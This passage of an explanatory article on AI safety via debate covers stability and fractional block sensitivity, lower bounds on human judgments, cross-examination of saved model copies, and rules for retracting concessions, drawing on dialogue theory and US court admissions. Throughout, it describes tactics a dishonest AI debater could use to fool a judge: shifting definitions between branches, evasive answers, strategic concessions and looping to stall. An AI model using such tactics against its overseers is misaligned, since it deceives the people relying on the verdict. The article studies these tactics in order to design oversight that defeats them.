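Barnes praised the technical work in a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, but she did not think the protocol solved the original examples. She pointed out that the stability requirement excludes arguments where errors accumulate, such as a proof in which every step must be correct. The current definition permits such a proof if ρ is at least as large as the number of steps at each level, but the reward for honesty then shrinks to about one divided by the number of leaves, and recursion loses its advantage.

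One way to make an argument stable is to support each claim with several independent pieces of evidence and take a majority vote. Barnes thought the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But someone has to check that the evidence is independent. If Alice presents five versions of one source as five sources, a single mistake can overturn all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say their protocol does not check for independence, and that it becomes necessary for safety if people rely on voting for stability.

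Proofs and other arguments with no spare evidence may need different treatment. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and use prover-estimator debate for less formal subclaims.

The debaters must also have similar knowledge. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that the theory assumes they can use the same methods, as two copies of one model could. If Alice were a stronger model, she could steer the debate away from the flaw and exploit errors in Bob's probabilities that he couldn't notice.

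### Fractional block sensitivity

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob needs even less knowledge, because he picks subclaims at random instead of estimating whether they are true. Alice's answers stand unless he happens to pick one. He can object only that her argument is too sensitive to errors.

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of answers such that reversing all of them reverses the conclusion. If a claim needs all of its subclaims to be true, and Alice says they are, each subclaim is a sensitive block on its own. If the claim needs a majority of 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support it, the smallest sensitive blocks contain 17 of those 66.

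Fractional block sensitivity is roughly the number of separate ways to overturn the argument without using any subclaim twice. With 66 papers, there is room for three separate blocks of 17, and 15 papers are left over. Allowing fractions of blocks takes the leftovers into account. Formally, each sensitive block *B* gets a weight *w*_B, and the fractional block sensitivity is the answer to this linear program:

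maximise Σ *w*_B over all sensitive blocks *B*

subject to *w*_B ≥ 0 for every block, and, for each subclaim *i*, Σ *w*_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain *i*.

Bob solves the dual problem, which has the same optimal value. He gives each subclaim a nonnegative weight *t*ᵢ so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and he minimizes the total weight. If the total exceeds the permitted level, ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random with probability proportional to its weight.

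Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that an argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, calculated at the correct answers, is at most ρ. The two are linked by how rarely each answer can be wrong if the conclusion is always wrong. For a two-thirds majority, each supporting answer has to be wrong about a quarter of the time, while for 100 subclaims that must all be true, each needs to be wrong only 1% of the time.

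### Bob's chance of catching a false answer

The proof that Bob's method works is short. Suppose that Alice's answer to the current claim is false:

1. Let *B* be the set of subclaims that she has answered wrongly. Correcting all of them would give the correct conclusion, which is the opposite of hers, so *B* is a sensitive block.
2. Bob's weights give every sensitive block a total of at least 1, so the subclaims in *B* have a total weight of at least 1.
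3. The weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, because otherwise Alice would already have lost.
4. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in *B* with a chance of at least 1/ρ.

If he does, Alice has to defend a false answer in the next round, and the same reasoning applies. The chance that she is still defending a false answer after *d* rounds, or has already lost, is at least 1/ρᵈ. The judge then checks the last answer directly.

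In the logic example, both claims must be true at every split, so ρ is 2 and Bob's guaranteed chance is 1 in 2ᵈ. He would have the same chance by guessing, so the protocol doesn't make that argument easier to refute. But the protocol can set the permitted level below 2, and then the dishonest debater loses in the first round.

### How many false stipulations a verdict can survive

The table applies the definition to a claim with 99 subclaims. The last column assumes that Alice's answers have the same structure at all four levels. Li and colleagues give ρ = 4 for a two-thirds majority, which is the value when the number of papers is very large. With 66 papers out of 99, ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

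| Aggregator | Alice's answers | False answers needed to overturn the conclusion | Fractional block sensitivity | Guaranteed chance of catching a false answer after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99 true | 50 | 1.98 | 1 in 15 |
| Majority | 66 true | 17 | 3.9 | 1 in 227 |
| Majority | 60 true | 11 | 5.5 | 1 in 885 |
| Majority | 50 true | 1 | 50 | 1 in 6.25 million |
| All must be true | 99 true | 1 | 99 | 1 in 96 million |
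| All must be true | 98 true, 1 false | 1 | 1 | Certain |

When all 99 subclaims must be true, Bob's chance of finding the flaw is no better than if he picked at random from the tree's 99⁴ (about 96 million) leaves. Requiring a bare majority of 50 is little better, because losing any of the 50 papers reverses the result. But if all 99 are required and Alice argues that the claim fails because one particular subclaim is false, only that subclaim matters, and Bob always picks it. An argument that a claim is false is therefore far easier to check under this aggregator than an argument that it is true.

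The number of stipulated subclaims that can be false without making the verdict wrong therefore depends on the aggregator and the margin. A majority conclusion that rests on 66 of 99 papers is still correct if 16 of those 66 turn out not to support it. One false stipulation is enough to overturn a conclusion that rests on only 50 of the 99 papers, or on 99 subclaims that must all be true. A judge who knows that the debaters left a few doubtful subclaims unchallenged can't tell how much this matters without knowing how those subclaims combine.

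It can also matter which stipulation is false. Suppose a claim requires A and at least two of B, C and D, and Alice says all four are true. The conclusion is overturned if A is false, but not if only B is. Bob's best weights are 1 for A and ½ for each of the others, which add up to 2.5, so he picks A 40% of the time and each of the others 20% of the time. If A is false, or if two of the others are, he has a 40% chance of picking a false subclaim. An honest debater with limited space could use the same weights to decide what to dispute, and should be much more reluctant to concede A than B.

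The limit must also suit honest arguments. If exactly 50 of 99 papers support a claim and the limit is 4, an honest Alice who has no better argument loses, even though she is right. Li and colleagues argue that this is reasonable when the judgments are fuzzy, since nobody should put much trust in a conclusion that one misjudged paper would reverse. Raising the limit to 50 would allow her argument, but Bob could then need millions of debates to catch a dishonest Alice at a depth of four.

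This protocol gives a stronger guarantee than prover-estimator debate for the same kinds of problem. The guarantee applies to each question separately instead of on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, so Bob doesn't need to adapt to a particular Alice.

### A limit on what any protocol can do

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. They consider a checker who sees the entire tree, may talk to Alice, and may ask for human judgments on *m* leaves, choosing each one after seeing the previous answers. An honest Bob is on the checker's side. If every split in the tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker who wants to be right with probability 1 − ε needs at least

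*m* ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

human judgments. For 99% reliability with ρ = 4 and a depth of four, that is 251 judgments. With ρ = 50, it is more than six million.

The proof relies on the fact that a checker limited to *m* judgments has to look at some leaves less often than others. Li and colleagues show that there is always a set of leaves that the checker looks at with probability at most *m*/ρᵈ, even though changing the human judgments on exactly those leaves would reverse the correct answer. The checker would therefore seldom detect such a change.

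The result assumes that each leaf is a different question, since a single judgment would settle the debate if they were all the same. It also treats human judgment as a black box, so the debaters and the judge can learn what a person would say about a leaf only by asking. Researchers in other areas of complexity theory have got much stronger results by using the internal workings of the checking procedure. Doing this for debate would require something like reading the code behind human judgment, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

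They are more hopeful about relaxing the assumption in some other way, or about using what Bob knows. Their protocol has no step where Bob gives his view of a subclaim, although he may be able to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes has similarly suggested a protocol that detects when the debaters understand an argument well enough to find its flaws. A debater who can tell a sound lemma from a false one at a glance could safely handle a long proof, even though a single false step would ruin it. The difficulty is showing the judge that the debater has this ability.

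## Keeping concessions consistent across branches

A debater can accept a statement in one branch and rely on its denial in another. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that there are nine primes up to 20, and also that each number from 2 to 20 breaks down into primes in only one way. No meaning of "prime" makes both statements true. Under the standard definition, which excludes 1, each number breaks down in only one way, but there are only eight primes. Counting 1 as a prime brings the total to nine, but then 6 breaks down both as 2 × 3 and as 1 × 2 × 3.

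The judge will examine only one of the two statements. If the honest debater disputes the count, the dishonest debater says that 1 is a prime because nothing divides it except 1 and itself. If the honest debater disputes the other statement, the dishonest debater concedes that 1 is not a prime. Each defence works in its own branch. The contradiction appears only when someone compares the two branches, and the debate produces only one. The iceberg argument relied on the same trick.

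### Questioning a saved copy

To prevent this, Barnes and colleagues added cross-examination to their rules, after a conversation with Chelsea Voss gave them the idea. It works as follows:

1. When a debater writes a claim, an objection or an answer, the developers save a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. The opponent can later pick any of these texts and write a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
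3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters. It has seen nothing that happened after it wrote the text, so it doesn't know which branch the debate followed.
4. The opponent can put the same question to several copies, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to use. The copies cannot communicate.
5. The opponent can then show the judge the question and answer in place of an argument. The transcript says whose copy answered.

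Copying a language model only means rerunning it on the transcript as it stood at the time. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends no time on it unless a debater quotes an answer.

In the example about primes, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent, "Does 'prime' include 1?" If the copy says yes, the honest debater disputes the statement about breaking numbers down. If it says no, they dispute the count. The copy can't choose the more convenient meaning because it doesn't know which statement the honest debater will dispute.

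The copies might also disagree. If each has an 80% chance of saying yes, ten of them have an 89% chance of producing at least one no, and the honest debater can show the judge both answers. But a dishonest debater can use the same method to look for careless answers. If each of an honest debater's copies has a 2% chance of giving one, there is an 18% chance that at least one of ten copies will. The judge sees only the answers that a debater selects, and may not know how many others there were.

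Cross-examination also settles what a debater has conceded. In a comment on the writeup, one of the researchers said they wanted to define a question by what a snapshot of its author would say it meant. A debater who accepts a claim would then accept it as the snapshot explains it, so neither debater could widen or narrow the concession later. The researcher was less sure how to define the original question, which neither debater wrote. Barnes and Christiano later had a "question-definer", a person who saw neither the debate nor the answer, explain what the physics problem meant.

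### Claims that both sides accept in advance

Debaters can also use cross-examination before the main debate begins. Each asks a copy of the other whether it accepts certain statements, and the statements both accept form a pool of agreed claims. Barnes and colleagues say the judge can take these claims to be true. In the example, the honest debater could ask whether 1 is a prime. If the dishonest debater says no, "1 is not a prime" goes into the pool and applies in every branch.

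Strategic agreement is harder when debaters must answer before the debate rather than during it, because they know less about what will depend on their answers. A debater who has already planned an argument can still agree strategically, since they know which statements the argument relies on.

The pool does nothing about mistakes that both debaters share, and such a mistake will then affect every branch instead of one.

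A debater may try to avoid committing to anything by replying that a claim is badly framed and that neither "true" nor "false" would be correct. Barnes and colleagues argue that this debater should be unable to use the claim later, because the opponent can show the judge the earlier answer. They also hope that an honest opponent can rephrase the question to deal with the complaint, and expose the evasive debater as unhelpful if the evasion continues. But they think a dishonest strategy that defeats cross-examination might well exist, and that it would probably combine evasion with inconsistency.

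### A computation too large to write out

Asking about one word is easy, but it is harder to ask about the computation mentioned earlier, whose states are too large to describe precisely to the judge. In the version that Barnes and colleagues work through, the machine runs for 2ⁿ steps and the dishonest debater claims a false final state.

In the first round, the honest debater can manage without cross-examination. They know the exact state halfway through that follows from the start, and the exact halfway state that would lead to the false ending. These two states must differ in at least one bit, so the honest debater asks the opponent for that bit. If it matches the state that follows from the start, the error is in the second half. If it matches the state that leads to the false ending, the error is in the first half. (The writeup has these the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

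This stops working after another round or two, because the disputed stretch then begins and ends with loosely described states, and the dishonest debater can still decide what the descriptions mean.

Cross-examination removes that freedom. The developers save a copy of the dishonest debater at the start, and the honest debater can ask it for any bit of any state. If the copy gives one answer to each such question more than half the time, those usual answers together describe every state in the computation exactly, even though nobody has written the description down. The honest debater runs on the same model, so it can predict the answers without asking.

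Since the final state is false, at least one step in this description must break the machine's rules. The honest debater heads for that step, choosing the half that contains it in each round. With 2⁶⁰ steps, about a billion billion, this takes 60 rounds. The last dispute is about one step, which involves only a few bits, and the judge can read them all. The dishonest debater has two options:

- They can stand by the bits that their copy would give, and the judge sees that the step is wrong.
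- They can change a bit so that the step looks right. The honest debater then asks the copy for that bit and shows the judge that the answer is different. If the copy gives its usual answer only 60% of the time, ten attempts will produce it at least once more than 99.9% of the time.

The copy serves the same purpose as the hashes in refereed computation, which commit a server to a whole state without requiring it to send that state. A hash is a much stronger commitment, though, because a server has to compute the state before it can compute the hash, whereas a model may answer questions about a state without having computed it.

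Barnes and colleagues claim that cross-examination extends what debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP. A problem is in NEXP if each "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, so the proof may be exponentially long. NEXP contains PSPACE, and theorists believe it is larger.

For example, suppose a short rule determines which of 2¹⁰⁰ points are linked, and the question is whether three colours are enough to colour the points so that linked points always differ. A proof would list 2¹⁰⁰ colours. With cross-examination, a debater who says three colours are enough doesn't have to list any, but a copy of the debater must be able to name the colour of any point. If two linked points have the same colour, the opponent finds them, asks a separate copy about each, and shows the judge the two answers. Without separate copies, the debater could hear which two points were in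 dispute and then choose different colours for them.

### Why cross-examination may fail

The NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real debaters could get some of the same benefit by representing large problems cleverly, but in December 2020 they wrote that this seemed too optimistic. If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, the judge can trust only conclusions in the much smaller class MA, which have proofs short enough for a computer to check quickly with the help of some random choices.

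A reader suggested a simpler way to keep such debaters consistent. Both would write out their whole argument at the start, and each could then quote contradictions or unsupported statements from the other's text. One of the researchers replied that this works whenever the argument is short enough to write out, and that they expected to run debates in a similar way in practice. Writing out the arguments covers the same complexity class, MA, so in theory cross-examination adds most where the debaters would need abilities they don't have.

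Another difficulty arises in training. Barnes and colleagues suspected that a game with cross-examination has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both debaters would stick to. They compare it to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, with all four players copies of each other. Teammates can't confer in secret, and they lose if they make different moves. If a team always plays rock, the other team predicts this and plays paper. If the teammates choose at random, the other team can't predict them, but their moves match only a third of the time. For any pair of strategies, then, at least one team can do better by changing.

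A dishonest debater's copies have to agree with each other, or the opponent will expose the contradiction. But if the opponent can predict what the copies will say, it knows which subclaim to attack. Barnes and colleagues expected this to produce strange or unstable behaviour in training. Their case for letting the judge assume that one debater is honest depends on training settling on the best strategy, so such behaviour would weaken it. Honest copies have less trouble agreeing, since they can all describe what they meant.

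The long computation also requires the honest debater to know what the opponent's copy will say. A commenter doubted that running on the same model guarantees this, because two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and not know how far the other had got. The reply was that the debaters could share the network's internal calculations as well as its trained weights, so in effect one model answers twice.

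Experiments with people need a substitute, because researchers can't copy a person. One option was to go back to an earlier point in the debate. The other, which the researchers had not tested, used teams of two. One member of each team leaves the room while the other two debate and write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If Alice thinks Bob has changed his meaning, Bob's partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers. Alice's team wins if her partner correctly guesses which answer came from Bob's partner.

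Commenters quickly found problems with this:

- A blind guess is right half the time, so a team with a 10% chance of winning should challenge even if Bob has been perfectly consistent.
- The challenge lets Alice's partner read the whole debate, which the other team's partner can't do. A team might challenge just to share information.
- If the rules allow only one challenge per debate, a dishonest team can use it early so that the honest team never gets the chance.

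One commenter proposed yes-or-no questions instead, with Alice winning if Bob and his partner disagree. Another pointed out that Bob's team could agree to always say yes. Alice could also ask something so obscure that two honest partners would probably answer differently. By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano were describing a version without the guessing, in which the partner answers the questions after reading only the early part of the debate. This gives debaters a reason to write clear notes about what they mean.

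### Answers that depend on earlier answers

Cross-examination holds debaters to one meaning, but they also need a way to say that two claims can't both be true. The 2020 rule lets them do this by having them answer each question as if the asker's earlier answers were correct. For example, if exactly one of A and B is true and neither debater knows which, the honest answers are 50% for A and 0% for B given A.

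The same rule solves a problem in the earlier logic example, where exactly one of four leaves is false and each is equally likely to be false.

| Leaf | Chance that it is true, on its own | Chance that it is true if all the earlier leaves are |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 75% | 75% |
| 1.2 | 75% | 67% |
| 2.1 | 75% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 75% | 0% |
| All four true | 32% if the leaves were independent | 0% |

The last row is the product of the figures above it. Only the right-hand column reflects the honest debater's knowledge that the four leaves can't all be true.

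A debater can assume an earlier answer without conceding it. The honest debater has said that A has only a 50% chance of being true, and keeps that answer when discussing B.

But the rule doesn't show where the flaw is. The two sides now disagree most about leaf 2.2. The dishonest debater says it is almost certainly true, while the honest debater says it must be false if the other leaves are true. On its own, leaf 2.2 is true three times out of four, so a judge who ignored that condition would usually side with the dishonest debater. To win, the honest debater has to convince the judge that the leaves can't all be true, perhaps with a separate argument that the conclusion is false. The judge may also have to consider what would follow from an earlier leaf that is in fact false.

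### Checks within a round and across branches

Several later protocols check a debater's answers only against other answers in the same part of the argument. For example, Li and colleagues' protocol requires Alice's subanswers to add up to the answer she is defending. This local check doesn't compare her subanswers with anything she would have said in another branch.

If every question has one fixed answer, a local check is enough for the proof. When Alice gives opposite answers to the same question in two branches, one of the answers is false. Bob doesn't need to find the contradiction, because his chance of catching a false conclusion is the same whether or not her answers contradict each other.

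The weak point is a word that changes meaning between subquestions. Alice could ask for the number of primes using one definition and ask about breaking numbers down using another. Both answers would be true, but together they wouldn't support her conclusion. Li and colleagues exclude this by assuming that the aggregator rejects any set of subquestions whose correct answers could lead to a wrong conclusion, and that people can easily verify that it does. In the primes example, someone would have to notice that the two definitions differ.

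Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) identify the same gap in prover-estimator debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe to use in a particular setting, compares debate with an ideal procedure that would expand every branch and have a judge decide every leaf. They warn that even this procedure could accept a false claim if a term has different definitions in different subclaims, because a judge who looks only at leaves may never compare the definitions. In the earlier example, a judge could spend 167 hours deciding all 10,000 leaves and still miss the problem.

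According to Buhl and colleagues, cross-examination avoids this failure because it penalises debaters for inconsistent claims at the same level. Prover-estimator debate has no such penalty. Bob must give probabilities to whole combinations of answers, which keeps his probabilities consistent with each other but doesn't stop Alice from using a word in two senses. Buhl and colleagues list this as an open problem called "gerrymandering concerns" and hope a future protocol can combine the two methods.

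Having a debater write everything down once also keeps them consistent. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen et al.) uses this approach in its debate about logic circuits. It calls its method cross-examination too, although Bob disputes only a single step. Alice writes one value for each gate's output, and every gate that uses that output has to use that value, so she can't rely on a 0 in one part of the circuit and a 1 in another. But she has to write out the entire computation, which she wouldn't need to do with a saved copy.

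Separate copies can also keep a debater from influencing random outcomes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use them in their debate about computations with random steps, the one in which Alice can introduce biases too small to challenge. At each step, each debater asks an independent copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers, keeps the fractional part, and uses it to decide what happens next. If either number is truly random, the result is too, so neither debater can influence it.

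Holland and colleagues propose a check for persistent errors that lets Bob challenge the average of Alice's errors over the last *N* rounds of this debate. The permitted average error is the permitted error for one round divided by √*N*. At a sensitivity of 1, it falls from about 0.17 percentage points for one round to about 0.017 for 100 rounds.

Holland and colleagues prove that an Alice who reports her estimates without bias still wins at least 60% of the time when her claim is true, while one with a large enough constant bias wins at most once in 150 debates. For a bias of 0.1 percentage points, such as reporting 50.1% instead of 50%, the proof requires a window of at least 45 rounds. But errors in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so an Alice who alternated between slightly high and slightly low estimates could still pass.

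## Whether a conceded subclaim can be reopened

Cross-examination stops a debater from changing an answer to suit the branch, but it doesn't help a debater who accepts a subclaim in good faith and later learns it is false. The rules must then specify whether the debater may withdraw the concession. Making concessions final keeps the debate short and lets each side build on what the other has accepted, but a mistake in the first round then stands until the verdict. If debaters can withdraw concessions, they can correct their mistakes, but a losing debater can keep the debate from ending by withdrawing one concession after another.

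Even a debater with the right answer may need to revise an earlier part of the argument. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument for a physics problem called "Three bergs". It had more than 20 statements, and they had followed only one branch to its end. They noted that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge ruled on one of these statements. To repair the argument, the debater would have to go back and rebuild that part around all the forces on the iceberg.

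*The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) gives an example of the harm that retracting a concession can do. One speaker gets another to admit that a certain man is trustworthy, and concludes that they must accept his statement. The second speaker then says that perhaps the man is not really trustworthy, which removes the admission that the first speaker's argument depended on.

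### When the last round decides everything

Under OpenAI's 2019 rules, a debate does not return to an earlier disagreement. Christiano told Demski in July 2020 that once a debate about X has moved on to a disagreement about Y, "we totally ignore the disagreement about X."

This rule guarantees that the debate ends. It also seems fair to a debater who challenges an objection and loses, since they could have conceded it. But a debater who wins the round about Y has not shown that they were right about X. If X depends on ten subclaims all being true, confirming one leaves nine that could still refute it. The rule relies on the honest debater disputing a false subclaim whenever there is one. If they dispute a true one and discover the real flaw in a later round, they cannot use it under the 2019 rules.

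### Returning with a penalty

In the same reply, Christiano described newer rules that he hoped to publish within the quarter. After debating Y, the debaters would return to X and make new arguments, and one of them might now realise that they should concede. A debater who had made an untenable claim about X would eventually be penalised for it, in addition to whatever they won or lost in the debate about Y. Christiano said he did not expect this description to be clear.

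In the primes debate, the debaters would first establish that there are four primes up to 10, not five, and then return to how many there are up to 20. The dishonest debater could concede that the answer is eight, or try a new argument for nine, perhaps by claiming that there are five primes from 11 to 20. The dishonest debater had earlier said there were four in that range, and the honest debater had accepted that number. Christiano does not say whether this agreement still binds them. If it doesn't, the dishonest debater gets a second chance to defend the same false total.

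The penalty makes it less attractive to make a false claim and concede it only if caught. Suppose a false claim gains the debater one win if the opponent misses it, which happens 30% of the time. If the debater could concede without penalty when caught, making the claim would risk nothing. To deter the claim, 70% of the penalty must exceed 30% of a win, so the penalty must be more than about 0.43 wins. If the opponent misses the claim half the time, the penalty must be more than one win.

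Since the penalty is for making the claim, conceding it later need not add to the penalty, and a debater who has made a false claim has no reason to keep defending it. But the penalty also applies to honest debaters who make mistakes, so a large one would make them reluctant to claim anything they weren't sure of.

Returning to earlier questions also takes time. If each question leads to one dispute, and there are three levels of dispute below the original question, the debaters debate four questions, one per round. If they return once to each question above the lowest level and open a second dispute there, they debate 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 questions.

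It is unclear how far this version got. In their December 2020 summary of their mechanisms, Barnes and Christiano still gave the win to whoever won the final round and did not describe returning to the earlier question.

### Replaying the debate after a surprise

For experiments with people, Barnes and colleagues did write a rule for going back, which they called good-faith backtracking. It works as follows:

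1. A debater asks a cross-examination question about something the opponent wrote in an earlier round, and gets an unexpected answer.
2. Both debaters go back to that earlier round.
3. The opponent confirms how they will answer the question from now on.
4. The debaters replay the debate from there, and the one who asked the question may make different moves.

Suppose the honest debater in the iceberg debate accepts that the iceberg's displacement increases, because they think "the iceberg" means only the ice. In round 3, they ask the opponent what the phrase means and learn that it includes the air. They go back to round 1, where the opponent confirms this meaning and has to keep to it. The honest debater can now withdraw the concession and dispute the statement, which is false if the air counts.

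Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each debater has correctly predicted every cross-examination answer they wanted to use. Barnes and colleagues consider this equivalent to having both debaters commit to their answers in advance.

The backtracking rule depends on good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep claiming to be surprised. Even if nobody abuses the rule, backtracking can take a very long time. If the debaters go back to each round once every time they reach it, they play the first round twice, the second four times and the tenth 1,024 times. Barnes and colleagues accepted this risk because backtracking was only a substitute for saved copies, which AI debaters could use instead. To make surprises rarer, Barnes and Christiano later asked human debaters to tell each other in advance, as far as possible, how they intended to answer.

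A debater can backtrack to correct a mistaken concession only if they misunderstood the opponent's words, not if they understood the claim and later discovered that it was false.

### Looping and the price of another round

A dishonest debater can also stall by repeatedly returning to the same question, even if the rules don't let debaters withdraw anything. Barnes and Christiano called this looping, and they meant the recursion payment, a small penalty for choosing a branch, to discourage it.

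Suppose a win is worth 100 points and a debater gives up two points for each choice. If neither debater gives up any points, the judge is left with two competing answers and should trust neither, because nobody has defended either one down to something the judge can check. If only the honest debater does, and needs four more rounds to get there, they give up eight points and win.

The payments also deal with circular arguments, such as "A because B, and B because A". The honest debater can offer a different answer instead of paying to expose the circle. If the dishonest debater doesn't pay either, the judge has no reason to accept the circular argument. If the dishonest debater does pay, they lose points each time and never reach anything the judge can confirm. The same applies to an argument in which every statement rests on a new one without end. Such an argument loses to an answer with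 a finite argument and draws with an answer that has no support.

Looping is harder to stop when both debaters are willing to pay, because chance then decides who chooses. Suppose the honest debater needs to choose four times, and the dishonest debater repeats the same question whenever they get to choose. On average, the honest debater will need eight rounds. If the rules limit the debate to eight rounds, the honest debater has about a 64% chance of choosing four times before it ends. With a limit of 12 rounds, the chance rises to 93%.

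A dishonest debater who would otherwise lose may therefore find looping worthwhile. With a limit of eight rounds, they avoid defeat about 36% of the time. If an unresolved dispute counts as a draw, worth 50 points, looping gains them about 18 points on average. They choose about 3.5 times, so they lose only seven points in penalties if each debater is penalized just for their own choices. The penalty would have to exceed about five points per choice to make looping not worthwhile, and the honest debater would face the same penalty.

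Debaters could also be allowed to reopen a concession by giving up some of their score, which would let them correct a mistake. Barnes and Christiano say that a debater who gives up score chooses where to recurse, but they don't say whether the debater may choose a claim they have already accepted. If that isn't allowed, a mistaken concession stands even when the debater would give up most of their score to correct it.

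### Commitment stores in dialogue theory

Philosophers who study argument worked on this problem long before AI debate. In 1970, Charles Hamblin described formal dialogues in which each speaker has a commitment store, a running list of the statements they have accepted. Krabbe describes two moves in one of Hamblin's systems. With "No commitment", a speaker removes a statement from their own store. With "Resolve", a speaker points out that the other's store contains both a statement and its negation, and the other then has to drop one.

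The second move forces a correction, but with the first, Krabbe notes, both speakers could go on retracting forever. In *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995), he and Douglas Walton looked for rules that would permit useful retractions and prevent disruptive ones. They concluded that the rules must specify which retractions are allowed in each situation and what follows from them. The rules may differ between kinds of dialogue and kinds of commitment, and retracting should be "just a bit costly".

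Retracting one statement can require retracting others. In Krabbe's example, Peter says that the fine skating weather will hold, because John says that the almanac says so. This argument works only if both the almanac and John are reliable. When Olga questions the almanac, Peter gives it up and points to the weather reports instead. Under Walton and Krabbe's rule, he also gives up what he said about John, because it doesn't support his conclusion without the almanac. If he had given reasons for trusting the almanac, he would have to give those up too, along with any reasons supporting them. He keeps his conclusion, and Olga doesn't need to ask whether John is trustworthy.

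Recursive debate could use almost the same rule. A debater who withdraws a subclaim would also withdraw everything below it in the tree. If the aggregator requires every subclaim to be true, the argument then fails, but under majority vote the remaining subclaims can still support the parent claim.

Krabbe also distinguishes an assertion, which the speaker must defend if challenged, from a mere concession, which only lets the other side use the statement. If Olga agrees, at Peter's request, that the almanac is right, Peter can't then demand that she prove it. Similarly, an honest debater who accepts an opponent's subclaim doesn't have to defend it. If the debater later withdraws that acceptance, the opponent has to defend the subclaim, just as if it had never been conceded. A debater who concedes an objection may have to defend it, however, because the short outline of the 2019 rules makes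 the objection part of that debater's own argument.

In Krabbe's scheme, some concessions are mutable and others are fixed. Walton and Krabbe combined a permissive main dialogue with stricter dialogues inside it. A recursive debate could similarly make concessions final while the debaters argue about one subclaim, then let them revise those concessions when they return to the earlier question. Christiano's version could work this way, although he does not say so.

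*Nevermind* (Bussière-Caraes, Incurvati and colleagues, 2024) treats a retraction as a proposal to return what the speakers jointly accept to an earlier state, which they can work out from the record of the conversation. The other speaker may reject the proposal. A debate between AI systems has a complete transcript, so the earlier state is simple to restore. But the opponent should not be able to refuse a retraction, because a debater who benefits from a concession would always refuse.

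The dialogues Krabbe discusses also differ from AI debate in that they aim to settle a dispute. If Olga asks Peter why he thinks the weather will hold and he answers, "Well, maybe not", their dispute is over and the dialogue has succeeded. In a debate with assigned answers, one side has to keep defending an answer even after an opponent has refuted it, so it has a stronger motive to misuse a right of retraction than a speaker who only wants to settle the question.

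### Admissions in court

In US federal courts, the judge decides whether a conceded point can be reopened. Under Rule 36 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, one party to a lawsuit can ask another in writing to admit that something is true. According to the official committee notes reproduced in Crushendo's *Rule 36*, admissions are meant to make the remaining points easier to prove and to remove points that don't need to be in the case. Both are meant to shorten the trial, as concessions shorten a debate.

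According to Rule 36(b), reproduced in the Legal Information Institute's *Rule 36. Requests for Admission* (2018), an admitted matter is "conclusively established" unless the court permits the party to withdraw or amend the admission. The court may do so under two conditions:

- The change would promote the presentation of the merits, which means helping the court decide the real dispute.
- The court is not persuaded that the change would prejudice the party who asked for the admission, by making it unfairly difficult to pursue or defend the case.

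Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee success. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2007) held that a trial judge may still refuse.

vLex's *Requests for admission*, a guide for lawyers, explains that a party also admits a request by not answering it in time, although the admission binds only that party. In one case against the Internal Revenue Service, a party missed the deadline, could not show that the other side had agreed to extend it, and never asked to withdraw the resulting admissions. An appeals court upheld a judgment entered against that party without a trial.

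A court has better grounds than a debate judge for treating silence as acceptance, because the silent party received each request in writing and had a chance to answer it, while a debater under the 2019 rules may have run out of room to object. A closer equivalent in debate would be to ask a debater directly whether they accept a particular subclaim and treat only a refusal to answer as acceptance.

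*Rule 36* also bars the use of an admission against the party who made it in any other proceeding. This limit would suit debate well. Debaters may concede a false point because it matters little to the current question, but the same point could be decisive in a debate about another question. When developers run many debates about one question, carrying concessions over would also turn a mistake by one copy of a debater into a premise for all the others.

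Parties to a lawsuit can't stipulate what the law is; the judge decides that regardless of what they say. The *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois) let parties request admissions about facts, opinions of fact, and how the law applies to the facts. But according to vLex, a request may not ask about a pure question of law.

In a debate, the aggregator and the definitions of words are the closest thing to the law. Two debaters shouldn't be able to agree that six true subclaims are enough when the claim needs all ten, or to redefine "prime" in a question about prime numbers. Deciding whether 15 is prime is closer to applying the law to the facts. A judge who followed the courts' practice would therefore accept "15 is prime" as a stipulation, even if they doubted it, until a debater asked to withdraw it.

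Other features of Rule 36 are harder to apply to debate. A party who admits too much in court usually loses their own money or rights, so it seems reasonable to hold them to what they said. A debater who concedes too much loses only some score, while the person who relies on the verdict is harmed by the mistake. This is a reason to let debaters withdraw false concessions more readily than courts let parties withdraw admissions.

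Prejudice to the side that relied on a concession is also less of a problem in debate than in court. A litigant who relied on an admission for a year may have stopped looking for witnesses, and a court can't undo that delay. Developers can restore a debate to the round where the concession occurred, with the same depth remaining and debaters who have no memory of what followed.

The judge's discretion is the hardest part to copy. A court can hear evidence and ask questions before deciding whether a withdrawal would help. The judge in a recursive debate needs the debaters' help to understand the subject, and may be unable to tell a useful correction from an attempt to stall. Fixed conditions for withdrawal, or a fixed penalty, would require less judgment from the judge.

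### A concession contradicted in round 3

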